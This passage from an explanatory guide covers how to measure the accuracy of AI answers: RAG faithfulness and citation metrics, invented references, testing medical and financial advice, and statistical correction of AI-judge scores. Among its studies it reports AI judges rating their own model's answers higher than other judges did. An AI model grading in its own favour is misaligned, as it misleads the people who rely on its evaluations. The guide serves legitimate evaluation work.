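| Low faithfulness, high correctness | The model is answering from what it learned in training | Decide whether the use permits this, and test recent facts |
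| Low faithfulness, low correctness, high retrieval recall | The model is inventing or distorting content | Require support for each claim and allow abstention |
| High faithfulness, low citation precision | The system attaches the wrong sources | Repair the citation step |
| High citation precision, low citation recall | The system cites accurately but too rarely | Require a citation for each claim that needs one |

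These patterns suggest causes but do not prove them, and several can occur together, as they did with the kettle. A direct test is to put the correct document into the context by hand and ask the question again. If the answer is now right, the fault was in the search or the collection. If it is still wrong, a better search alone will not help.

### What RAGAS and RAGChecker compute

RAGAS is a widely used tool for scoring RAG systems. The original version, described in *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), needs no reference answer. To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks whether the context supports each one. The score is the share of statements that the context supports. For answer relevance, the model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the tool averages their similarity to the user's question. Context relevance is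 the share of sentences in the context that the model selects as useful for answering the question.

None of the three scores measures whether the answer is true. *ragR* (2026), a version for the programming language R, uses four metrics based on RAGAS: context precision, context recall, faithfulness and answer relevance. Its logs include a reference answer, so users can check whether the search missed something.

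Es and colleagues tested the original scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Two people chose the better item in each pair, and the RAGAS scores matched their choices 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. When the researchers asked the same model to rate faithfulness directly from 0 to 10, its ratings matched people's choices 72% of the time, which suggests that splitting answers into claims helps. But in each faithfulness pair, one answer was written with the Wikipedia page and the other without it. Finding one unsupported claim in an otherwise sound answer is harder, and the 95% figure does not measure how well RAGAS does that.

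*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares the answer's claims with a reference answer and the retrieved chunks. It sorts the wrong claims by whether they appear in a relevant chunk, an irrelevant chunk or no chunk. It also measures context utilization, which is the share of reference points in the retrieved chunks that the answer includes. For the kettle answer, this is 6 of 7, or 86%.

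Ru and colleagues tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. In the best system, which used GPT-4, the retrieved text supported 93% of the claims, but only 62% were correct. The retrieved text supported about 85% of the wrong claims. Part of the gap between 93% and 62% comes from the scoring, because RAGChecker counts a claim as wrong if the reference answer does not support it. For example, it would reject the true claim that the customer can exchange the kettle.

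The same tests show why developers should not tune retrieval in isolation. Raising the number of chunks from 5 to 20 increased retrieval recall from 61.5% to 77.6%, but the answers' overall F1 score rose only from 51.7 to 53.4. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did not turn most of the extra evidence into better answers, and they took slightly more wrong claims from the surrounding text.

To see whether the scores matched human preferences, two people compared 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's overall score had a correlation of 0.62 with their judgments, compared with 0.70 between the two people. The best RAGAS metric reached 0.48, but it measures similarity to a reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about RAGAS's faithfulness score. On correctness alone, RAGChecker's correlation fell to 0.50, compared with 0.64 between the two people. That level of agreement is good enough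 to help compare systems over many questions, but not to decide whether a particular answer is right.

### Do citations support the text?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, lists three ways a citation can fail: the source may not exist, it may not support the specific claim, or it may be inadequate for what the user intends to do. Citation precision and recall measure only support. A small study in mice, for example, could fully support a sentence about a treatment and still be a poor basis for taking the treatment.

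SourceCheckup, published in 2025, checks each statement in a medical answer against the sources the answer cites. According to Stanford HAI's account of the preprint, 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with retrieval had no support in their sources, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. If every response had five statements, and each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, about 83% of responses would contain an unsupported statement. Unsupported statements therefore probably cluster in particular responses, so a tester should report both rates.

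In the largest recent audit of a search assistant, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. It classified 89.0% of the claims as supported, 4.1% as contradicted by a cited page or having sources that disagreed, and 7.0% as not addressed by the pages. Citing more credible sites made little difference to how well the claims matched their sources.

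This 11% is compatible with Oumi's finding that just over half of Overviews were correct but contained an unsupported claim, even though the rate is much lower, because it is a share of individual claims and Oumi counted whole Overviews. Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims per Overview. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only 22% of Overviews would have support for every claim.

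Xu and colleagues' figure is also uncertain. They could not read social media pages, and about 13% of the citations were to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, so those pages may have supported some of the claims labeled "unsupported". People checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the 100 were from the category for clearly supported claims. That category contained 85% of all claims, so a modest error rate in it would change the overall result.

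Deep-research systems run many searches and write long reports with citations, which gives them more opportunities to attach a source to the wrong claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. Checking only that a link works and leads to a relevant page would therefore miss most of the failures.

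The cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models could search more. With a limit of two tool calls (searches or other actions), the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble combining so much information. Their scoring rule may also have contributed, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, the rule would check more sentences against sources that the model had not cited for them.

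In 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues introduced *DeepTRACE*, which makes a grid of statements and sources. One version marks which sources each statement cites, and another marks which sources support it. In their worked example, 4 of 7 citations point to a source that supports the statement, for a citation accuracy of 57%. The grid has ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, for a "citation thoroughness" of 40%. Thoroughness is stricter than citation recall, because a statement that cites one of three supporting sources passes on recall but gets a third of the credit for thoroughness.

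On 303 questions, GPT-5's deep-research mode had a citation accuracy of 79%, compared with 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims, and its judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's on 100 checks, so small differences between systems mean little.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research system to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, but the two audits tested different models and used different rules for pairing sentences with sources and deciding what counts as support. Citation figures are therefore useful for comparing systems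 within one audit but not across audits.

### Tracing a citation error to its origin

In a deep-research system, several AI agents may handle a fact before it reaches the report. Typically, a searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which agent introduced an error. The method starts with a sentence in the final report that lacks proper support and compares it with what the last agent received. If that agent made the error, the search ends. Otherwise, the method repeats the check on the agent that supplied the supporting text.

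The method sorts errors into four types. The agent may have written something its input did not support, relied on input that had no citation, dropped all the citations, or kept only some of those needed. The first is a faithfulness problem, while the other three can occur in a true sentence.

On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%, yet the method traced 85% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. This is partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. It is also because the method works backwards and stops at the first fault, so it attributes the error to the orchestrator whenever both agents made a mistake.

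Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each repair raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without noticeably changing report quality. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gain is promising but not certain. The diagnosis is also imperfect, since its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

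### Invented references

Invented references are a separate failure and are easier to check, because nobody has to judge whether a text supports a claim. *ReportBench* (2025) gives two examples. One report cited a nonexistent web address for a claim about estimating the number of passengers on a bus. In another, OpenAI's deep-research system cited a real paper but credited it to Kulkarni, who was not one of its authors. Searching for the address would expose the first error, but finding the second requires comparing the citation's details with the paper.

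The number of invented references in published research is rising. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study in The Lancet that examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. A second study, covering four collections of papers, estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated references appeared in 2025. The gap between the two totals does not mean that either is wrong, because the studies used different papers and methods, and the Lancet figure is a count of cases found while the other is an estimate of the total.

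Automatic checks can raise many false alarms, because a real reference may contain a typing error or be missing from a database. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspect references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The corrected version lowered the rate to about 0.14%, after finding that most of those cases came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

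A person should look up a suspect reference by title, author and identifier before calling it invented. A working link does not prove that the reference is real, since it may lead to a different document. Developers can also compare each cited address with the log of pages their system retrieved, as Hirsch and colleagues did. An address missing from the log may still be real, but the system did not get the claim from that page.

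## Measuring the accuracy of recommendations

The tests described so far score statements that are either true or false. People also ask AI assistants for recommendations, such as whether to see a doctor about a headache, how to invest savings or which laptop to buy. A tester can check the factual claims that these answers usually include, but a recommendation can be poor even if every fact in it is right.

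Suppose someone with £5,000 to spare asks whether to pay off a loan or put the money into a pension. Both may be sensible, and the better choice depends on the loan's interest rate, the person's tax rate, any employer contribution and how soon they might need the money. It may take 30 years to see the result. Even then, good advice can turn out badly if markets fall, and nobody can observe how the other choice would have turned out.

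Testers therefore compare advice with something they can observe now, such as a guideline, expert opinion or the decisions users make. They also have to specify who is asking. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that finance experts think AI advice works best for very basic questions and for users who supply a lot of data about themselves. A test should also include less basic questions that leave out details, because a good assistant may need to ask for those details before recommending anything.

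### Agreement with a published guideline

Testers can turn professional bodies' published guidelines into a list of points a good answer should include. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this for painful diabetic neuropathy, a form of nerve damage that often causes burning pain in the feet, in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*. In July 2026 they put 60 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. They kept questions that met a common need or on which bad advice could cause harm, but did not write questions to provoke errors.

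Each question had six expected points, such as when to see a professional. An answer earned 2 for covering a point fully, 1 for covering it vaguely and 0 for omitting or contradicting it. The median score was 67%, or 8 out of 12, for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 54% for Doubao. The researchers finalized the list the day before scoring began, but three days after they finished collecting the answers. If they had finalized it before collecting any, they could not have adjusted it to suit the answers.

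This kind of score mostly measures coverage. An answer that leaves out a warning gets the same zero as one that tells the patient to do the opposite. It also doesn't measure whether the advice suits a particular patient. Gu and colleagues note that the choice of drug can depend on age, kidney function and other medicines, but their questions didn't include patient profiles. A high score is therefore evidence of sound general advice, and only if the guideline is sound and up to date.

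### Ratings by several experts

Many questions have no guideline, so testers ask experts to rate the answers. The experts should not know which system wrote each answer, and should rate independently before discussing anything. In a study by Gu and colleagues, four doctors and a nurse practised on 25 answers to other questions, then rated all 300 answers in random order with the chatbots' names removed. They discussed their disagreements only after submitting their ratings.

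Experts can disagree widely about advice. When the personal finance site Money graded ChatGPT and Gemini, its graders were sometimes two letter grades apart. At the Australian law firm Allens, different practice groups marked answers to 30 difficult legal questions, and a central team then moderated the marks. Moderation makes marks more consistent, but it also hides how much the graders differed, so testers should measure agreement between graders before moderating their marks.

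The share of answers on which two experts agree is a misleading measure when most answers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share on which they agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two experts rate 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both call 86 safe, both call 6 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 8, and each expert calls 4 of those unsafe. They agree on 92%. But each expert calls 90% of the answers safe, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, so the experts achieved just over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

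The raters in the neuropathy study did much better, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.874 for safety. In the final ratings, 9.3% of answers were unsafe. At that rate, chance agreement would be about 83%, so pairs of raters must have agreed about 98% of the time.

Kappa becomes uninformative when almost every answer gets the same rating. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* reported 96.9% agreement among reviewers on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, but a kappa of −0.03. With nearly all answers rated accurate, chance alone would produce about that much agreement. The set had too few bad answers to show whether the reviewers could recognize one, so the low kappa is not evidence that they were careless. A high kappa does not prove that ratings are correct, because experts who trained together on the same rules can agree and all be wrong.

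### Grading errors by the harm they could cause

Gu and colleagues rated safety separately from accuracy, because a mostly correct answer can still be dangerous and some incomplete answers are safe. They called an answer unsafe only if they could identify a plausible way for it to cause harm. They found 28 unsafe answers among the 300, and classed 10 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as major. One of the major cases involved soaking a numb foot in warm water, which can burn a patient who cannot feel the temperature.

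A tester can turn such labels into a single score by giving each level a weight. Suppose one chatbot makes nine minor errors in 60 answers and another makes three major errors in 60. The first has the higher error rate, 15% against 5%. If a minor error counts as 1 and a major one as 10, the first scores 9 for harm and the second 30. If a major error counts as only 3, both score 9. No experiment can determine the right weights, so testers should publish the number of errors at each level and let readers apply their own.

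Any harm score is easier to interpret with a human comparison, because a chatbot's error rate could look alarming and still be lower than that of the people a patient would otherwise ask. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, scored answers 0 if they were inaccurate or lacked key information and −1 if they were completely inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful. About 5% of the chatbots' answers scored 0 or −1, compared with 17% of the experts' answers.

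The choice of questions matters as much as the scale. In an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues found that 20% of chatbots' medical answers were "highly problematic" and another 30% "somewhat problematic". According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the researchers gave five chatbots 50 prompts each in February 2025, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer was problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. Two experts in each field rated the answers against criteria set in advance, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

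Tiller and colleagues chose fields prone to misinformation and wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards bad answers, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often patients get dangerous advice. They acknowledge that these choices may have overstated the problem. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The models were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. These chatbots refused only two of the 250 prompts, which is good evidence that they often went along with a misleading question.

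The share of chatbot answers that a study counts as bad depends heavily on how bad an answer must be to count. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues rated 22–43% of four chatbots' answers to patients' questions as problematic, but only 5–13% as unsafe.

### A strict checklist for financial advice

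In September 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn's own specialists ran the test, asking 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

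*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked each question five times and left one retired model out of the average. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The questions ranged from general financial literacy to scenarios in which several tax rules interact, so Saturn did not choose them all to be hard.

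| | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All questions, average of 17 models | 57% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Best model, hard questions only | 67% |

An all-or-nothing rule produces high failure rates even when most of each answer is right. If a question had eight required points and an assistant had an independent 90% chance of including each one, it would pass only 43% of the time, which is also the average in Saturn's test.

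Most of the failures were omissions: 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%. These two categories together account for only about 5% of all answers, so the 57% failure rate is not a hallucination rate.

The all-pass rule gives a missing caveat the same weight as a ruinous mistake, though some omissions are also serious, since a missed tax deadline can cost as much as a wrong rule. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, describes two of the worst errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule, an error that could have cost a user £17,500. In another test, a model invented a rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Severity labels would have shown how common errors this serious were.

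The average also depends on Saturn's mix of easy and hard questions. Which? ran a smaller test of five free AI tools, using 15 common personal finance questions chosen from search trends, and these are closer to what people ask. Saturn also has an interest in a high failure rate, because its customers compete with free chatbots for the public's attention. These points don't make Saturn's findings wrong. If the same marking rule applied to easy and hard questions, the gap between them is too large for the marking alone to explain.

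### Checking constraints and rankings

A tester can check some parts of a recommendation without an expert. If a user asks for a hotel in York with step-free access for under £120 a night, the tester can look up whether each suggested hotel exists, where it is, what it charges on the user's dates and whether it has step-free access. Suppose an assistant suggests five hotels. All five exist, four are in York, four have step-free access and three charge under £120, but only two meet every condition. Then only 40% of the recommendations are usable, even though at least 60% meet each condition.

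The check should also cover limits that the user did not mention or got wrong. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have broken the tax rules. A tester who checked only whether the investments added up to £25,000 would have passed the advice.

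A hotel or an investment can pass every check and still be a poor choice. For products, films and similar items, testers can better assess whether recommendations match users' preferences by comparing them with what people later chose. Suppose a tester hides the last month of a viewer's history and asks an assistant to recommend five films based on the rest. If the viewer watched two of the five during that month, precision at 5 is 40%. The formula is the same as for search results, but here "relevant" means that the person later chose the item.

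Precision at k doesn't account for the order of the list, which matters because people tend to look at the top. A common alternative, discounted cumulative gain, divides the credit for each hit by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position. Hits in first and second place add 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 to the score, while hits in fourth and fifth place add 0.43 + 0.39 = 0.82, about half as much.

Both measures use the viewer's history as the right answer. A film that the viewer never came across counts as a bad recommendation, even if they would have loved it. The history also reflects whatever the old system promoted, so a new assistant can score well by imitating that system. For health or money, people's later choices may be mistakes. These measures work best for matters of taste where users choose often and a poor suggestion does little harm.

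### Does the advice stay the same?

Repeating a question matters for recommendations as well as facts, although two different recommendations can both be acceptable. In late 2025, Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the startup Gumshoe.ai tested how much product and brand recommendations vary. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the volunteers completed 2,961 runs, and the chance of getting the same list twice from ChatGPT or Google was below 1 in 100.

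An exact match is a very strict test, so rare matches don't show that the recommendations are close to random. Suppose an assistant has ten brands to choose from and includes each one, independently, 70% of the time. Two runs agree on any one brand with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so they agree on all ten only 0.4% of the time (0.58¹⁰), even ignoring order. Yet each brand's 70% rate would be steady over many runs. *Study: AI Tools Give Wildly Inconsistent Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes the same pattern in the SparkToro results. Single lists were not a usable measure, but the share of 60 to 100 runs in which a brand appeared was. O'Donnell's company tracks AI recommendations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

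One list shows a shopper only a small sample of what the assistant might suggest, so testers need to measure how much the lists overlap. If two lists of five brands share four, they contain six different brands between them, and their overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Consistent lists aren't necessarily good ones, because an assistant could recommend the same bad product every time.

Another test changes only a personal detail that should not affect the answer. Michigan Public reports that researchers concluded an AI model suggested riskier financial moves for men than for women. To test for this, a tester could send the same savings question 20 times as a man and 20 times as a woman. If the assistant recommended a high-risk fund in 14 of the first 20 runs and 8 of the second 20, that would not be enough to establish a bias, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 11% of the time.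 The tester would need more runs and more than one savings question. The tester should also decide beforehand which details are irrelevant, since a person's sex can properly affect medical advice, for example.

Small changes in wording can have serious effects too. In a trial reported in Nature Medicine in 2026, two people sent chatbots very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

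### Measuring what people decide

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested the decisions people made after using a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios focused on common conditions, and the researchers did not design them to mislead the models.

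The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The models did much better on their own than in conversation with people.

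| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

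The table shows that part of the loss occurred during the conversation. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. More was lost afterwards, because many participants' final answers left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants were only slightly better at picking out relevant conditions, which made up 38.7% of those in their final answers.

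The trial's random assignment allows a comparison with ordinary search, which testing the model alone cannot provide. The trial is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and its models date from 2024. Current models would probably do better on the scenarios alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether this improvement would help the people using them.

The study also tested two cheaper substitutes for human participants. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The second was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. They also varied too little.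 In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

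## Using an AI judge and correcting for its mistakes

A test that asks 1,000 questions several times each produces more answers than most teams can afford to grade by hand, so most large tests use a judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. A judge is cheap to use, but its mistakes tend to be in the same direction, so grading more answers does not average them out. To correct for them, a tester needs an audit set, a smaller set of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

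### Setting up a judge

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard way to use an AI judge for question answering. The judge receives instructions, the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, then marks that answer correct or incorrect. To measure faithfulness, the tester gives the judge the context instead of a reference answer. The same setup can also run live to detect hallucinations.

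The AI judge's instructions should contain the same marking rules that people would follow. A different model version or wording of the instructions can change the judge's error rates, so the tester should choose both before the audit and keep them unchanged.

The accuracy of an AI judge that grades against a reference answer depends on the quality of that reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that reference-based judging wrongly passed only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A person checking such a judge for mistakes should start with the answers it failed.

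Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves before grading. This made them much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answers were right, but a judge that was confident in a wrong answer would mark correct answers as wrong.

### Known biases

Judges can reward features of an answer that are unrelated to its accuracy. The best-known is length, though the evidence is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from US clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, although longer medical answers may also be more complete. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any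 of 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired answers with expanded versions of themselves. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content, four of five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Judges can also favour confident wording. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including one towards assertive answers, and found even strong judges highly susceptible to several of them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references sway judges, which is a particular problem in a test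 for hallucinations.

Many judges also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names and compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicians' review is incomplete, so the study does not yet show whose rankings are closer to a doctor's.

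*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in four families of older open models, although no judge graded its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Familiarity may partly explain this, since judges predicted their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

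Other tests have not found this preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in three families. Results also depend on the type of grading. When Ansari and colleagues studied marks instead of rankings, four judges were clearly generous to their own answers, but GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. A tester grading answers as right or wrong can't assume that a biased judge will favour its own answers.

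The order of two answers can also affect which one a judge prefers. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, 55% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Newer judges do better, but Norman and colleagues found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs and still clearly favored one position. Repeating a judgment is therefore a poor test of whether it is right. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie.

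Using several judges corrects only some of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of judges in the same jury were highly correlated, so a majority vote often repeated the same mistake. A judge that does well on one public benchmark can also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another. The tester therefore needs to measure the judge's errors on the kind of answers it will grade.

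### How the judge's errors change the score

Two numbers describe a judge that gives only pass or fail verdicts: q1, the share of right answers it passes, and q0, the share of wrong answers it fails. If failing an answer counts as flagging it, q0 is the judge's recall and 1 − q1 is its false-alarm rate.

Let θ be the assistant's true accuracy. The judge passes a share q1 of the right answers, which contributes θq1 to the score. It also passes a share 1 − q0 of the wrong answers, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The accuracy it reports is therefore

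p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Suppose q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7, and the assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge passes 810 of the 900 right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so it reports an accuracy of 84% instead of 90%. If the assistant got only 500 right, the judge would pass 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones, and report 60% instead of 50%. On average, this judge's estimate is too low when the true accuracy is above 75% and too high when it is below 75%.

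Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

With a reported accuracy of 84%, the corrected accuracy is (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.6, or 90%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges.

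The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. J is also the share of a real improvement that appears in the raw score, so with J = 0.6, an assistant that improves by 10 points appears to improve by 6.

An AI judge can agree with people most of the time and still give a misleading score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts on legal answers with human ones.

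| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: fail | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. But it passed only 62.1% of all the answers, while people marked 72.0% as right, so the raw score was about 10 points too low. Here q1, the share of right answers that the judge passed, is 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85, and q0, the share of wrong answers that it failed, is 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.97. The correction recovers the 72%, as it always does when the audit set and the test set are the same.

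The opposite fault, accepting wrong answers, inflates a system's score. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), AI judges of feedback on faulty student programs passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With q1 = 0.96 and q0 = 0.25, a system that was right half the time would score 85.5%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score 93.9%.

### The margin of error

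A tester never knows q1 and q0 exactly, and uncertainty about them carries over into the corrected figure. Suppose the judge grades n answers, and the audit set has m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

For the assistant with a true accuracy of 90%, 1,000 judged answers, and an audit set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000134, 0.000021 and 0.000729. Their sum is 0.000884, and dividing by 0.6² gives 0.00246. The square root is 0.0496, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.7 percentage points either way. The tester can say only that the accuracy is between about 80% and nearly 100%.

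About 85% of that variance comes from the 200 human labels. Judging a million answers instead of 1,000 would only narrow the margin from 9.7 points to 8.9, while using four times as many human labels would narrow it to 5.9. The uncorrected score of 84% has a margin of only 2.3 points, but its interval doesn't contain the true accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this judge, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy unless that accuracy was near one of a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

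The mix of right and wrong answers in the audit set also matters. Most answers from a 90%-accurate assistant are right, so an error in q1 affects the result more than an error in q0. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using its error rates to choose the mix. In this example, their rule gives about 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, which reduces the margin to 8.4 points with the same number of labels.

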